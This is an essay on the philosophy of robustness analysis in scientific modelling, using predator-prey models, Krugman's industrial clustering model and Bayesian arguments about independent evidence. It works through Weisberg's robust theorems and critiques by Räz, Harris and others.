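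The shared records can also mislead both teams. Suppose boats land 1,000 tonnes of fish a year but report only 800, and both teams correctly assume the boats catch a quarter of the stock. The true stock is 4,000 tonnes, but both simulations will put it at about 3,200, however different their equations are. If the second team had tuned its simulation to sonar surveys, the unreported fish would not have affected its estimate. That estimate might have been 4,100 tonnes, and both teams would have seen from the disagreement that there was a problem. If the two estimates had matched, they would have supported each other much as Perrin's did.

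Dethier's formula applies to both pairs of simulations, with a higher V for the pair tuned to different data. But estimating V requires knowing which data and assumptions the simulations share and how these affect the output. That is feasible for two small fishery models, but Dethier concedes that for large climate models, which have many interacting parts and calibrated constants, it is virtually impossible to judge how much their agreement adds.

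## Weisberg's reply: robust theorems about a shared causal core

Dethier's defence treats each model's output as evidence about the result. Weisberg had earlier defended Levins without treating outputs this way. In his account, scientists compare models to discover a conditional, that if a system has a certain causal structure, a certain result will follow. They need other grounds for believing the conditional, and further grounds for believing that the system they care about has that structure.

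### Finding and stating a robust theorem

The procedure has four steps, some of which a modeller can carry out together. The first is to examine a varied group of models of one phenomenon and look for a result they share. Weisberg's example is the Volterra principle. He adds a ceiling K on the prey population to the original predator-prey equations, which changes the prey's growth term from ax to ax(1 − x/K). He then also limits the predators' appetite, so that each predator's catch changes from bx to s(1 − e^(−bx/s)), which levels off at s when prey are plentiful.

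Suppose that a, b, c and d have the same values as in the earlier poison example, that the ceiling is 100 prey, that the maximum catch is 5, and that five eaten prey still yield one new predator. The same poison, which lowers the prey's growth rate a and raises the predators' death rate c, each by 0.2, then shifts the equilibrium of each model as follows:

| Model | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
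| Original equations | 25 → 35 | 10 → 8 |
| Ceiling on prey | 25 → 35 | 7.5 → 5.2 |
| Ceiling on prey and limited appetite | 35 → 60 | 9.1 → 5.5 |

The sizes of the shifts vary, but the directions don't.

The next step is to find the structure that produces the shared result. In all three models, the number of prey depends on how fast the predators die, and the number of predators those prey can support depends on how fast the prey grow. Weisberg takes his general description of this structure from an ecology textbook by Roughgarden.

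So far the modeller has only a mathematical fact. In the third step she interprets it, by deciding which features of real animals the terms in the equations stand for. She can then state the robust theorem:

*Other things equal, if predator numbers depend mainly on how fast the prey grow, and prey numbers depend mainly on how fast the predators die, then a poison that kills both species will leave more prey and fewer predators.*

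The theorem doesn't mention sharks, lynxes or any other particular species. It covers any system with this structure, real or merely possible.

The last step is to test how far the theorem holds by changing the situation slightly in as many ways as possible. The Volterra principle, unlike the endless cycle, still holds when the prey population has an upper limit. Weisberg hopes that enough of this work might eventually replace the vague phrase "other things equal" with a list of the conditions under which the theorem fails.

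Räz found a gap in this part of the work. The table shows equilibria, but with a ceiling of 1,000 prey instead of 100, the populations in the last model cycle permanently around their equilibrium. Volterra had proved that the equilibrium of his own equations is also the average over a cycle, but Weisberg offered no such proof for the model with limited appetite. Without one, an ecologist may not be able to infer from a shift in the equilibrium how the average number of fish will change.

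### Three ways of varying a model

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness according to what the modeller varies. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes in the constants, such as doubling the predators' death rate. It has structural robustness if it survives changes in which causes the model includes, such as adding a limit on the prey population. It has representational robustness if it survives a change of mathematical framework. To test this third kind, they replaced the equations with simulations in which individual animals live and die partly by chance.

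Changing the modeling framework can change the results. The documentation for a wolf-and-sheep simulation in NetLogo, a program for building such models, explains that the classic equations underestimate extinctions in small populations because they allow fractions of an animal. The equations let a wolf population recover from a tenth of a wolf, which is impossible in the simulation because it uses whole animals.

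In one of Weisberg and Reisman's simulations, one or both species died out whatever the settings. They did not count this against the Volterra principle but added a carrying capacity, after which both species survived and the principle held. Houkes and Vaesen object that they had used the principle as a design specification for the new model, so the model's agreement with the principle could not support it.

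That is partly unfair. A poison can't increase the prey where no prey survive, so Weisberg and Reisman needed both species alive to test the principle. The repaired simulation might still have shown fewer prey after the poison. But Houkes and Vaesen also point out that ecologists already regarded the principle as well documented, and they think people would have doubted the simulation if it had contradicted the principle. If they are right, the exercise was a better test of the simulation than of the principle.

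### Low-level confirmation

Orzack and Sober worried that Levins was confirming claims about animals without observing them. Weisberg replies that a robust theorem gets its support from low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a mathematical framework can adequately represent a kind of target system.

Weisberg imagines a biologist who has watched a population follow the logistic equation for 20 generations. She might predict that it will continue to do so, which is reasonable but risky, since a drought could change how it grows. A much safer claim is that if the population continues to grow logistically, the logistic equation will continue to predict its size. Scientists rarely argue for such a claim in print. Their confidence in it comes at least from having made correct predictions with the mathematics, and sometimes also from mathematicians' study of it.

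For predators and prey, the framework is a pair of linked differential equations. Ecologists have reason to think that such equations can represent ecological relationships, so when one feature of the equations depends on another, they may interpret this dependence as causal in any system the equations describe. Comparing models does not give them this reason. Weisberg writes that robustness analysis helps to identify robust theorems, "but it does not confirm them". Harris, in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, cites this passage as a reason to doubt that Weisberg is one of the philosophers who think robustness confirms.

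Low-level confirmation is too general to explain why the Volterra principle deserves more trust than the endless cycle. Both follow from linked differential equations, and the past success of such equations supports both equally. But the cycle appears only if nothing limits the prey, which isn't true of any lake, while the principle holds with or without a limit. By comparing models, a scientist learns that the theorem's condition can be less demanding than the original equations suggested, and so more likely to hold in a real lake. The comparison therefore adds more to the theorem's usefulness than Weisberg's denial might suggest, even if it gives the framework no support.

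### From the theorem to a real system

Suppose a fruit grower wants to know whether spraying her trees will leave her with more aphids. She can't use the robust theorem to answer this until she has evidence that ladybirds are keeping the aphids down. She could net a few branches to keep the ladybirds out. If the aphids multiply there, the causal core is probably present in her orchard. If they don't, a shortage of sap may be holding them back, in which case killing ladybirds won't increase their numbers. She also has to rule out interference, such as new ladybirds flying in from next door after she sprays, or a fungus killing the aphids.

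Weisberg agrees that a direct investigation like this is the most reliable way to apply a theorem. But modellers usually turn to robustness because data are hard to get, so he offers a partial substitute. If the models of a phenomenon are sufficiently varied and all contain the common structure, he thinks it "very likely" that the real phenomenon has a corresponding structure.

This is the weakest step in his paper. The models contain the structure because modellers put it there. If they did so after watching ladybirds eat aphids, then those observations support the core, and building more models on them adds no further support. If they did so because that is how the field writes predator-prey equations, the models only show what the field assumes. The step is also hard to reconcile with his statement that robustness does not provide confirmation.

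Without that step, the reply mostly accepts Orzack and Sober's objection. Weisberg does not dispute their argument as it applies to arbitrary sets of models. He answers that a robust theorem is a conditional, which can be true even if every model that led to it is false, so the models' idealizations are no reason to reject it. But to predict that her aphids will increase, the fruit grower needs to know that the causal core is present in her case, and she can't learn that from the models' agreement.

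Having to confirm only the causal core is still an improvement, since a scientist can test whether ladybirds control aphids by putting a net over a branch, and no test that simple could confirm a whole set of equations. But this doesn't help a scientist who hoped that agreement among models could replace observations she can't make.

### When a general proof is available

If the core alone entailed the result, one proof would do the work of any number of models. Räz supplied such a proof for a wide class of predator-prey equations, adapted from the biologist Georgii Gause:

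dx/dt = axf(x) − p(x)y

dy/dt = p(x)y − cy

Here f(x) describes how crowding affects the prey's growth, and p(x) is each predator's catch, in units chosen so that one unit of prey becomes one new predator. Räz assumes that as the prey become more numerous, f stays the same or falls and p rises.

The predator population is constant when p(x) = c. A poison raises c, so p(x) must be larger at the new equilibrium, which requires more prey. The prey population is constant when y/x = af(x)/p(x). The poison lowers a, the extra prey can't raise f(x), and p(x) has gone up, so there are fewer predators per prey animal. This proves the principle as a claim about the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium, provided both species survive the poison.

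All three models in the table are special cases of these equations, so the proof makes comparing them unnecessary. It also reveals a condition that the comparison missed. Weisberg and Reisman's version of the principle requires only that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Räz shows that even then the principle can fail if the prey breed faster as they become more numerous, which is plausible when they are scarce.

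Suppose that f is 0.3 with 25 prey and 0.6 with 35, and that hunting works as in the original equations. The poison then raises the equilibrium number of predators from 3 to 4.8. With these numbers the equilibrium is unstable, so real populations would drift away from it, but Räz argues that the principle can fail at stable equilibria too. Weisberg and Reisman could say that other things are not equal in such a case. However, none of the three models in the table has prey that breed faster when there are more of them, so a modeller who compared only those three would not have known to list the exception.

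Often nobody has a general proof. Räz doubts that there is one covering both equations and simulations of individual animals, because the two may share no mathematical structure. Even among equations, it isn't clear how to word the principle for a food web in which one species eats a second and is eaten by a third. Weisberg says that in such cases theorists sometimes have to rely on experience and judgement to decide whether two models contain the same structure.

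Comparing models can then still show that the result does not need a particular assumption, because the result survives in a model without that assumption. But Räz warns against combining such findings. If the result survives without one idealization in one model and without a second in another, it may still need one or the other. Only a model without either can settle that, and there may not be one that yields the result. When a proof does exist, people often come to look for it by comparing models. Räz's own proof began from Weisberg's examples.

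### Choosing the family of models

Houkes and Vaesen aimed their argument about credible families of models at Weisberg in particular. They would restrict every robust theorem by beginning it with "For all systems represented by a model family".

An ecological example shows how much the choice can matter. De Boer (2012), in *Which of Our Modeling Predictions Are Robust?*, reviews results that depend on whether a food chain has an odd or an even number of levels. If we add a top predator that eats only the other predators to the model with a ceiling on the prey, the middle predators have to be just numerous enough to feed the top ones. If that number is 2.5 at first, there are 75 prey. A poison that raises the top predators' death rate from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the number of middle predators to 3.5, and the prey fall to about 56. The poison now reduces the prey whatever the constants, as long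 as all three species survive. This doesn't refute Weisberg and Reisman's principle, which is explicitly about two species. But De Boer notes that it is hard to establish how many levels a real food web has, since some predators are rare and disease is common.

Houkes and Vaesen's main case comes from technology. Researchers have used a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations to model how ballpoint pens replaced fountain pens, with the two products as competitors. In simulations by Saviotti and Mani, technologies in highly competitive markets disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived, over a range of settings. Even if mobile phone models really do disappear that fast, it would be premature to conclude that competition is the cause. Saviotti and Mani varied only the settings within the competition model, and there are rival models in which consumers imitate one another or old products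 wear out.

The choice of family also causes trouble for low-level confirmation. If this confirmation covers linked differential equations in general, it gives no reason to favour the competition equations over others. If it covers those equations in particular, the analysis assumes the family's credibility and can't improve it. If it covers a single model, scientists already have a model they can trust and hardly need the rest. This last problem closely resembles Orzack and Sober's complaint that agreement is redundant when the true model is known.

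Weisberg can reply that he never expected robustness to show that the family of models is credible, and that he asks for separate evidence about the core. This is a fair answer for the Volterra principle, because ecologists have independent reasons to think that predators limit their prey. Houkes and Vaesen think that he may have conceded too much. They allow that agreement among the diverse members of a credible family may give some additional reason to believe the shared prediction. How much depends on the case, and they offer no general way to measure diversity.

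### Complex systems and varied evidence

In a predator-prey model, a modeller can point to the terms that produce the result. This is much harder in the complex models of ecosystems and the global climate that the philosopher James Justus considered in *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012). A climate model combines an atmosphere, an ocean, ice and many adjusted constants. If a dozen such models agree about future rainfall in one region, their builders may be unable to isolate what the models have in common and show that it is responsible for the result. They then cannot state the "if" clause of a robust theorem. Weisberg could answer that they have not yet completed his procedure and so have no theorem to defend. But he recommended robustness analysis for highly complex systems in particular, and his worked example has only two species and a handful of constants.

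Justus also criticized the view that robustness confirms a claim by providing varied evidence, as agreement between two different instruments does. The contrast between measurements and models matters here too, since the thing measured affects the measurement, whereas rainfall in 2080 has had no effect on any model that predicts it.

The best answer is to look for variety in the observations behind the models. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, Lloyd limits her claim to cases where differently built models repeatedly reproduce something scientists have observed, and where the parts that differ have independent support. A later paper, *Robustness of Climate Models*, likewise attributes any warranted confidence to the models' causal consistency rather than to their agreement. On Lloyd's view, if two models represent clouds differently, each based on its own field measurements,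 and both reproduce the warming of the last century, they could support their common core. They would add much less support if they differed only in untested guesses about clouds.

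## Varying the auxiliary assumptions to find what a result depends on

Field measurements can support one way of representing clouds in a model over another, but many assumptions have no such support because the modeller chose them only to make the equations solvable. To test whether her result depends on one of these auxiliary assumptions, she can keep the model's core, replace the assumption with a different one and derive the result again. If the result no longer follows, it depended on the assumption. If it still follows, it doesn't need that assumption, though it may need something the old and new assumptions share.

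Economics journals rarely take a complaint about an unrealistic assumption seriously unless it comes with a new model that shows what changes without that assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues defend this habit as robustness analysis carried out by a whole profession. The core assumptions, which they call substantial, describe the causes the modeller wants to make claims about, and she hopes these assumptions are true. The auxiliary assumptions are either Galilean, which leave out a real cause, or tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. Volterra made a Galilean assumption when he left out any limit on the prey's food, and a tractability assumption when he let each predator's catch rise in exact proportion to the number of prey.

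If a result disappears once the modeller puts back a real cause that the model had left out, she may have learned that this cause matters in the world too. But the result was probably an artefact of the mathematics if it disappears when she swaps one convenient curve for another.

### Why factories cluster

The main case in the 2010 paper is a model that the economist Paul Krugman published in 1991 to explain why industry concentrates in some regions. Two regions start out identical. Factory workers can move between them but farm workers can't. Factories produce more cheaply on a large scale, so each firm prefers to make everything in one place. Shipping goods between the regions costs money. A firm that moves to the region with more factory workers has more customers nearby. Workers there can choose from more products without paying for transport, which attracts other workers. But firms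 in the crowded region face more competition, and the farm workers in the other region still need goods. Krugman's result was that industry clusters when economies of scale are large, firms have a lot of power over their prices and transport is cheap.

He needed some false but convenient assumptions to derive it. One was "iceberg" transport costs, meaning that part of every shipment melts on the way. If a fifth melts, a firm has to send 125 units for 100 to arrive. This saved him from modeling a transport industry. He also used a formula for consumers' tastes under which a 1 percent price rise cuts a firm's sales by a fixed percentage, whatever the current price.

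In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues replaced both assumptions with linear transport costs and a formula for tastes under which customers' sensitivity to price varies with the price. Other economists changed the production side, so that factories employed unskilled workers as well as skilled ones. Krugman's main result still held after all these changes. Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that it depends on the realistic assumption that goods are costly to move, and not on the assumption that they melt on the way.

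Two of the more dramatic results were less robust. In Krugman's model, a small change in conditions can suddenly shift industry from an even spread to full concentration, and a temporary shock can have permanent effects. The shift becomes gradual if the crowded region suffers from congestion. In the 2002 model, the shift is still sudden, but temporary shocks do not have permanent effects.

The main result also fails if farm goods are expensive to ship, because industry then stays spread out even when manufactured goods are cheap to move. Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that the failure reveals a further cause, which Krugman had set aside, and they keep the theorem for cases where that cause is weak. This is reasonable here, since farm goods do cost money to ship. But economists who can always explain a failure by saying that other things weren't equal will seldom have to give up a theorem.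 Kuorikoski and colleagues acknowledge that modellers can be wrong about whether to keep one. They would base the decision on how confident modellers were in the assumption beforehand and whether the failure has a sensible real-world interpretation.

### The test on predators and prey

The predator-prey model is simple enough to test by hand. We can limit the prey to a capacity of 100 and keep the other constants from the earlier poison example. The predators still hold steady when there are 25 prey. At that number, each prey animal adds 1 × (1 − 25/100), or 0.75, to the population per unit of time, which is enough to feed 0.75/0.1 = 7.5 predators. If a poison kills both species at a rate of 0.2, the predators need 35 prey to hold steady. The prey's growth rate is then 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, which is enough to feed 4.5 predators. The poison still increases the prey and reduces the predators,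 so the Volterra principle holds with the capacity limit added.

The earlier table gave 5.2 predators for this case because the poison there lowered the constant a, while here it kills prey at a separate rate. How the poison enters the equations is itself an auxiliary assumption, and the direction of the change doesn't depend on it.

We can also vary which species the poison kills:

| Poison kills | No limit on prey | Capacity of 100 prey |
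|---|---|---|
| Neither species | 25 prey, 10 predators | 25 prey, 7.5 predators |
| Prey only | 25 prey, 8 predators | 25 prey, 5.5 predators |
| Predators only | 35 prey, 10 predators | 35 prey, 6.5 predators |
| Both species | 35 prey, 8 predators | 35 prey, 4.5 predators |

If the poison kills only prey, there are still 25 prey in both models. If it kills only predators, the number of predators doesn't fall in the model without a limit. So a theorem that shows there will be more prey and fewer predators in both models has to assume that the poison kills both species.

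The table also shows an artefact. Boyce, Carpentier and Linnell (2025), in *Coexisting with large carnivores based on the Volterra principle*, note that in Volterra's equations, hunting only the predators increases the prey but has no particular effect on the number of predators. People who cull wolves would not expect this lack of effect on predators, and it disappears once the equations include a limit on the prey population.

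The assumptions a result depends on can change with how the result is worded. Philosophers often state the Volterra principle as a rise in the ratio of prey to predators. With a carrying capacity of 100, a poison that kills only prey raises this ratio from 3.3 to 4.5, so the result, worded this way, doesn't depend on the poison killing predators.

### Assumptions that stay in every model

Both models in the table still allow fractions of an animal and assume that no animal enters or leaves. Such undischarged idealizations are the basis of the best-known objection to this kind of test. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argue that robustness analysis is a way of discovering hypotheses and that its power to confirm them has been greatly exaggerated. They say that modellers can treat a structure shared by several models as a real causal mechanism only if they show that the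 result doesn't depend on any of the models' false assumptions. That would require replacing every false assumption with a true one, which modellers rarely manage. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robust theorems cannot specify causal mechanisms.

One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time. Horn checked whether his result needed the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. He didn't do the same for his other false assumptions.

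Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, presents the problem as a dilemma. When a modeller replaces an assumption, the new one is either true or another idealization. If it is true, she can use it and doesn't need robustness. If it is an idealization, she still has something to worry about. But Odenbaugh now thinks this worry is manageable for someone who doubts a particular idealization. On his view, it is unmanageable only for someone who distrusts idealization as such, and that person would have to give up the scientific study of complex systems.

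Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that modellers never replace every false assumption, since the only model without any would be reality itself. They argue that if one falsehood stopped a model from representing a cause, a physicist who used a value for the gravitational constant that was off by about 0.3 percent would not be representing gravity. They add that the same standard would make it pointless to correct some of a model's idealizations unless one could correct them all. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, likewise think that philosophers over-idealize how scientists correct idealizations, and that scientists can justify inferences from models in other ways.

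This defeats the demand for a model with no false assumptions. But the comparison with gravity is less helpful for ecology or economics. A physicist can calculate how much a 0.3 percent error in the constant will change her answer. Ecologists can't usually do this for an assumption such as a closed population, so if nobody has varied that assumption, it might be harmless or might be producing the result.

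Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also cite a theorem from auction theory, which states that under certain conditions different kinds of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue. The theorem fails if bidders' valuations aren't independent, as when several oil companies bid for one field and each would revise its estimate if it saw the others'. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that the test is meant to reveal this kind of dependence. Economists know that the theorem depends on independent valuations, so nobody should trust it where that assumption is false, even if it still holds when many other assumptions are changed.

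Kuorikoski and colleagues count on competition to find such weak points. A modeller may want her own result to be robust, but her rivals have a reason to show that it isn't, and they may know different mathematics. This helps only with assumptions that somebody is willing to drop. Krugman's tastes formula and its replacement, for example, both describe consumers who get as much satisfaction as they can from their money. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that if a whole field never questions such a framework, robustness analysis won't bring it closer to the real causes, but they don't think this is true of economics or biology.

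### Replacing one assumption at a time

The test as described so far requires a modeller to remove one assumption and leave the rest alone. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling*, argues that modellers often can't do this with tractability assumptions, because the rest of the mathematics depends on them.

Lisciandra's main example is iceberg costs. If a tenth of a shipment melts every 100 kilometres, the first 100 kilometres add 11 percent of the factory price to the cost of a delivered unit, and the tenth 100 kilometres add 29 percent. Critics find it implausible that each stretch adds more than the last. But Krugman pointed out that iceberg costs preserve the constant sensitivity to price on which his model relies, so one can't replace them with a more ordinary freight charge. Lisciandra quotes the economist Philip McCann, who considers traditional transport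 costs analytically incompatible with this family of models.

The 2002 model seems to contradict McCann, since it replaces iceberg transport costs with linear ones and industry still clusters. However, Ottaviano and colleagues also changed the formula for tastes, as one would expect if the two assumptions depend on each other.

Clustering follows in a model that has neither iceberg costs nor Krugman's formula for tastes, so it requires neither. Replacing each assumption in a separate model would not have shown this, as Räz's warning about combining such findings implies. But if clustering had disappeared when both were replaced together, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

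Lisciandra's objection is stronger where the whole framework changes, as when Weisberg and Reisman moved from equations to simulated animals. A simulation adds many new assumptions about how each animal moves and feeds. The standard robustness argument traces a result to what the models share, so a modeller has to match the parts of one model with the parts of the other, and it may be unclear how to do so. Agreement between the two frameworks might seem even more impressive because they differ so much, but Lisciandra replies that arguing from their difference is no longer the standard argument.

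O'Loughlin and Li (2022), in *Model robustness in economics*, think that Lisciandra misunderstands the aim. The modeller must keep a component, such as the cost of transport, but can change the mathematics that expresses it. That works for Krugman's model, where anyone can recognize a transport cost in either form. Rice is more pessimistic, arguing in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into accurate parts that account for the models' success and inaccurate parts that don't matter, because the idealizations distort the features that make a difference.

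### Covering the range of possibilities

A modeller may be able to deal with an idealization without knowing which alternative assumption is true. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, point out that the alternatives sometimes cover all the possibilities, and that she can then discharge the whole set at once.

With the constants used here, the poison raises the prey from 25 to 35 and lowers the predators whenever the capacity for prey is above about 44. An ecologist who knows that a lake can support between 60 and 500 prey therefore doesn't need the exact figure. She is in the same position as Orzack and Sober's doctor, except that she is uncertain about one assumption instead of a whole model. But she does need evidence for the range, because if the capacity were 30, the poison would wipe out the predators and the prey would fall from 25 to 24. Fuller and Schulz accept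 this requirement and think that scientists may well have such evidence about the parts of their models that vary.

Fuller and Schulz's own example is a set of models of ocean waves, each with a sea floor of uniform depth. The real floor is uneven, so strictly speaking none of these models is true, even if their depths cover the whole range. Fuller and Schulz say the set covers the possibilities only if the unevenness has no effect on the waves. If it might, the modeller has to vary the unevenness as well. Their defence therefore works for some idealizations, as they say themselves, and relies on knowing which features can be ignored.

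In *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?* (2025), Fuller also argues that the test guards against error only when no single replacement for an assumption is clearly best. Biologists know that animals come in whole numbers, so if a result disappears when they count whole animals, they should believe the more accurate model, and if the result remains, its support still comes from that model. Newton treated each planet as if it were the only one orbiting the sun because he lacked the mathematics to do otherwise, but everyone knows the better assumption there too. Such cases call for correcting the model. Fuller concludes that the label "tractability assumption" is a poor guide to when the test applies, since it describes why a modeller adopted an assumption and not whether a better one is available.

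By this standard, limiting the prey mostly corrected the model, because no real population can grow forever. The assumption about the predators' appetite is better suited to the test. The previous section used the curve s(1 − e^(−bx/s)) for each predator's catch, with a maximum of s = 5. Ecologists also use bx/(1 + bx/s), which rises at the same rate at first and levels off at the same maximum. If their field data are rough, they might have no reason to prefer either curve.

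With the first curve and a capacity of 100, the prey rise from 35 to 60 and the predators survive. With the second, there are 50 prey and 10 predators before the poison. Afterwards the predators would need about 117 prey to survive, which is more than the habitat can hold, so they die out and the prey settle at 80. Both curves give more prey and fewer predators, but they differ on whether any predators survive, which a wildlife manager would want to know.

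### Elk, wolves and grizzly bears

Each of these tests shows only what follows from certain equations. Boyce and colleagues regard the Volterra principle as mathematically very robust, but they cite Orzack and Sober on the need to check it against observation. Boyce and colleagues found relatively few field tests. In one, spraying with the insecticide DDT increased the numbers of a scale insect that damages fruit trees and reduced those of the ladybirds that eat it.

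They also describe Alberta, Canada, where people hunt both elk and wolves. Elk numbers have grown since the wolves recovered more than 30 years ago, which wildlife managers had not expected. This fits the principle, though without a comparable area where nobody hunts, it is hard to know how much of the increase is due to hunting. In the Rocky Mountains, elk have declined. Grizzly bears there have become very effective at killing elk calves, and hunters aren't allowed to shoot the bears. An ecologist could add a protected predator to the equations, but she would first have to know that the bears were eating the calves.

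## Coincidence and independence: treating models as witnesses

Another defence of robustness doesn't depend on replacing assumptions one at a time, which is slow and isn't possible with every model. If three strangers each tell the police that a getaway car was green, the police will probably believe them, since people who had misremembered the colour would be unlikely to all name the same one. Many scientists reason in much the same way when different models agree. Kuorikoski and colleagues adopt Wimsatt's version of this idea, that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if separate and independent methods agreed on a conclusion that did not correspond to anything real.

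The three strangers' agreement would be weaker evidence if they had discussed the car before giving their statements. The argument about models likewise depends on what "independent" means and whether models that share a core can be independent.

### Three reports of one result

Suppose a model of a certain kind has a 0.8 chance of yielding R if R is true and a 0.3 chance if R is false. If a scientist starts with a probability of 0.5 for R and finds that one such model yields it, her probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. If three such models yield R and their errors are unrelated, she can multiply the chances. The probability that all three yield R is 0.8³ = 0.512 if R is true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is false, so her probability for R rises to 0.512/(0.512 + 0.027), or about 0.95. But if two of the models are disguised copies of the third, as in Dethier's example, her probability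 stays at about 0.73.

The multiplication is valid if the reports are independent conditional on the hypothesis. For two reports, E₁ and E₂, this means:

P(E₁ & E₂ | R) = P(E₁ | R) × P(E₂ | R)

P(E₁ & E₂ | not-R) = P(E₁ | not-R) × P(E₂ | not-R)

So for someone who already knows whether R is true, learning that one model yields R is no further evidence about whether the other does. For someone who doesn't know, the reports may still be dependent. For example, a newspaper and a radio station usually give the same score for a baseball game because both cover the same game. But if you already know the score from being there, hearing it reported correctly on the radio gives you no further evidence about whether the newspaper will get it right.

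Conditional independence is enough for the second report to add support, but it isn't necessary. Once one model has yielded R, a second report raises the probability of R whenever it is more likely if R is true than if R is false. Suppose that, after the first report, the second has a probability of 0.9 if R is true and 0.7 if R is false. The probability of R then rises from 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.88 if the two reports were conditionally independent.

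### Why different assumptions are not enough

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call methods ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They think this kind of independence is not sufficient for an argument from agreement, though many philosophers have treated it as if it were.

Sometimes the methods are less different than they look. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw what seemed to be a new structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, and Stegenga and Menon trace the misleading agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples.

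More surprisingly, they show that agreement can mislead even without a shared weakness of this kind. They imagine a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of whom live in La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood; both figures are 40 percent for the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 percent of the others. Together, the clues lower the probability to a third, even though the tests on the hair and blood shared no questionable assumption.

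Stegenga and Menon prove that this can't happen if each clue supports the hypothesis and the clues are conditionally independent. They add that the guaranteed gain may be small, and that experimenters often can't tell whether the condition holds. Machine-learning researchers can at least measure how often two trained models make the same mistakes, but an ecologist with two sets of equations seldom has a record of errors to compare.

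Stegenga and Menon exclude agreement among models from their paper, but the same arithmetic applies to it. Suppose the three models' reports are independent if R is true, but if R is false, a shared false assumption makes every model yield R once one has. After the first report of R, a second has probability 0.8 if R is true and 1 if R is false, so it lowers the probability of R from 0.73 to 0.68.

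### Independence between derivations

It is not obvious how to apply conditional independence to models, because whether R follows from a core and an auxiliary assumption is a matter of logic, not chance. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore define independence in terms of what modellers believe before they do the mathematics. Given that R is correct, a modeller should regard whether R follows from the core with one auxiliary as roughly independent of whether it follows with another. She should have no positive reason to think that if one auxiliary leads her into a certain error, the other will too.

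They think Krugman's formula for tastes and its later replacement meet this standard, because both are false but distort the economy in different ways. They also give an example from Wimsatt that fails it. Many models of evolution implied that selection between groups of animals has no effect, but according to Wimsatt the models shared a hidden bias towards explaining everything at a lower level.

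Harris (2021) rejects both the coincidence argument and this definition in *The epistemic value of independent lies*. If several different scales all read 300 pounds when a person steps on them, the person's weight would explain the agreement, because it causes each reading. But if several models with different false assumptions all yield R, their agreement is as puzzling if R is true as if R is false, unless someone can explain why these models would tend to get it right.

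This is a problem for the figures of 0.8 and 0.3. If nothing connects the truth of R with what the models imply, the two figures should be equal. In that case, neither one report nor 300 would change the probability of R.

Harris objects that models in a family can never meet the definition of independence, because they share a core by definition. Suppose an ecologist knows that a poison increased the prey and reduced the predators in a lake, but she hasn't worked out what any model implies about it. She has little idea whether two models will yield this result. Then she derives it from the first, the Lotka-Volterra equations. She will now expect the second to yield it as well, because it has the same core. The two derivations are therefore not independent given R.

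She is right about the condition, but failing it doesn't always weaken the evidence. If R is true, the ecologist's raised expectation makes two agreeing reports more likely, which by itself strengthens their support for R. But she would have the same expectation if she knew the poison had done the opposite, since the models would still share a core. Dependence weakens the evidence when it makes agreement on a falsehood more likely. Schupbach had already objected that models with many unrealistic assumptions in common are likely to be wrong together.

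Harris finds a related gap in the mathematics behind the 2010 argument. Kuorikoski and colleagues relied on a proof by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which assumes that an unreliable instrument gives random readings. A broken scale might do that, but an unreliable model may be biased in one direction, and several models with the same bias will agree.

### Harris's repaired version

Harris then tries to improve the argument by having the modeller take as given the causal hypothesis that R depends on C in the real world, instead of R itself. Someone who already believes that predators and prey control each other in the way the Volterra principle describes will expect every model with this core to yield the principle. Finding that one model does so should hardly change what she expects of the next.

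Harris thinks this version usually fails too, for two reasons. The first is that models with some different auxiliary assumptions usually share others. If two predator-prey models both treat the number of animals as continuous, then a result derived from one is a clue to what the other will yield, even for someone who accepts the causal hypothesis. She allows that models built in completely different frameworks, such as a set of equations and a simulation of individual animals, might avoid this problem.

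The other reason applies even to those models. A modeller may think that at most one of two curves for the predators' appetite is adequate. If the model with the first curve yields the expected result, she has more reason to think the first curve is adequate and the second isn't. She should then be less confident that the model with the second curve will yield the result.

The second reason is correct but seems to matter much less than the first. Suppose each model has a 0.8 chance of reporting R if the causal hypothesis is true. However strongly the models compete, a report from one can't lower the chance of a report from the other below 0.75, because each fails to report R only 20 percent of the time. Shared auxiliaries could weaken the evidence far more, by raising the chance of a second report from 0.3 to nearly 1 if the hypothesis is false. In the later *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris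 (2025) turns to Schupbach's account, which treats robustness as a form of explanatory reasoning.

### Support without independence

In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen (2024) accepts that the 2010 condition fails and that agreement among models does not generally justify the coincidence argument. But he thinks modellers never needed the condition for incremental support. If a modeller can still derive R after replacing auxiliary A₁ with A₂, she already has more reason to credit C. Lehtinen argues that Harris's own observation supports this, since the first derivation raises expectations for the second only because the core may be what produces R.

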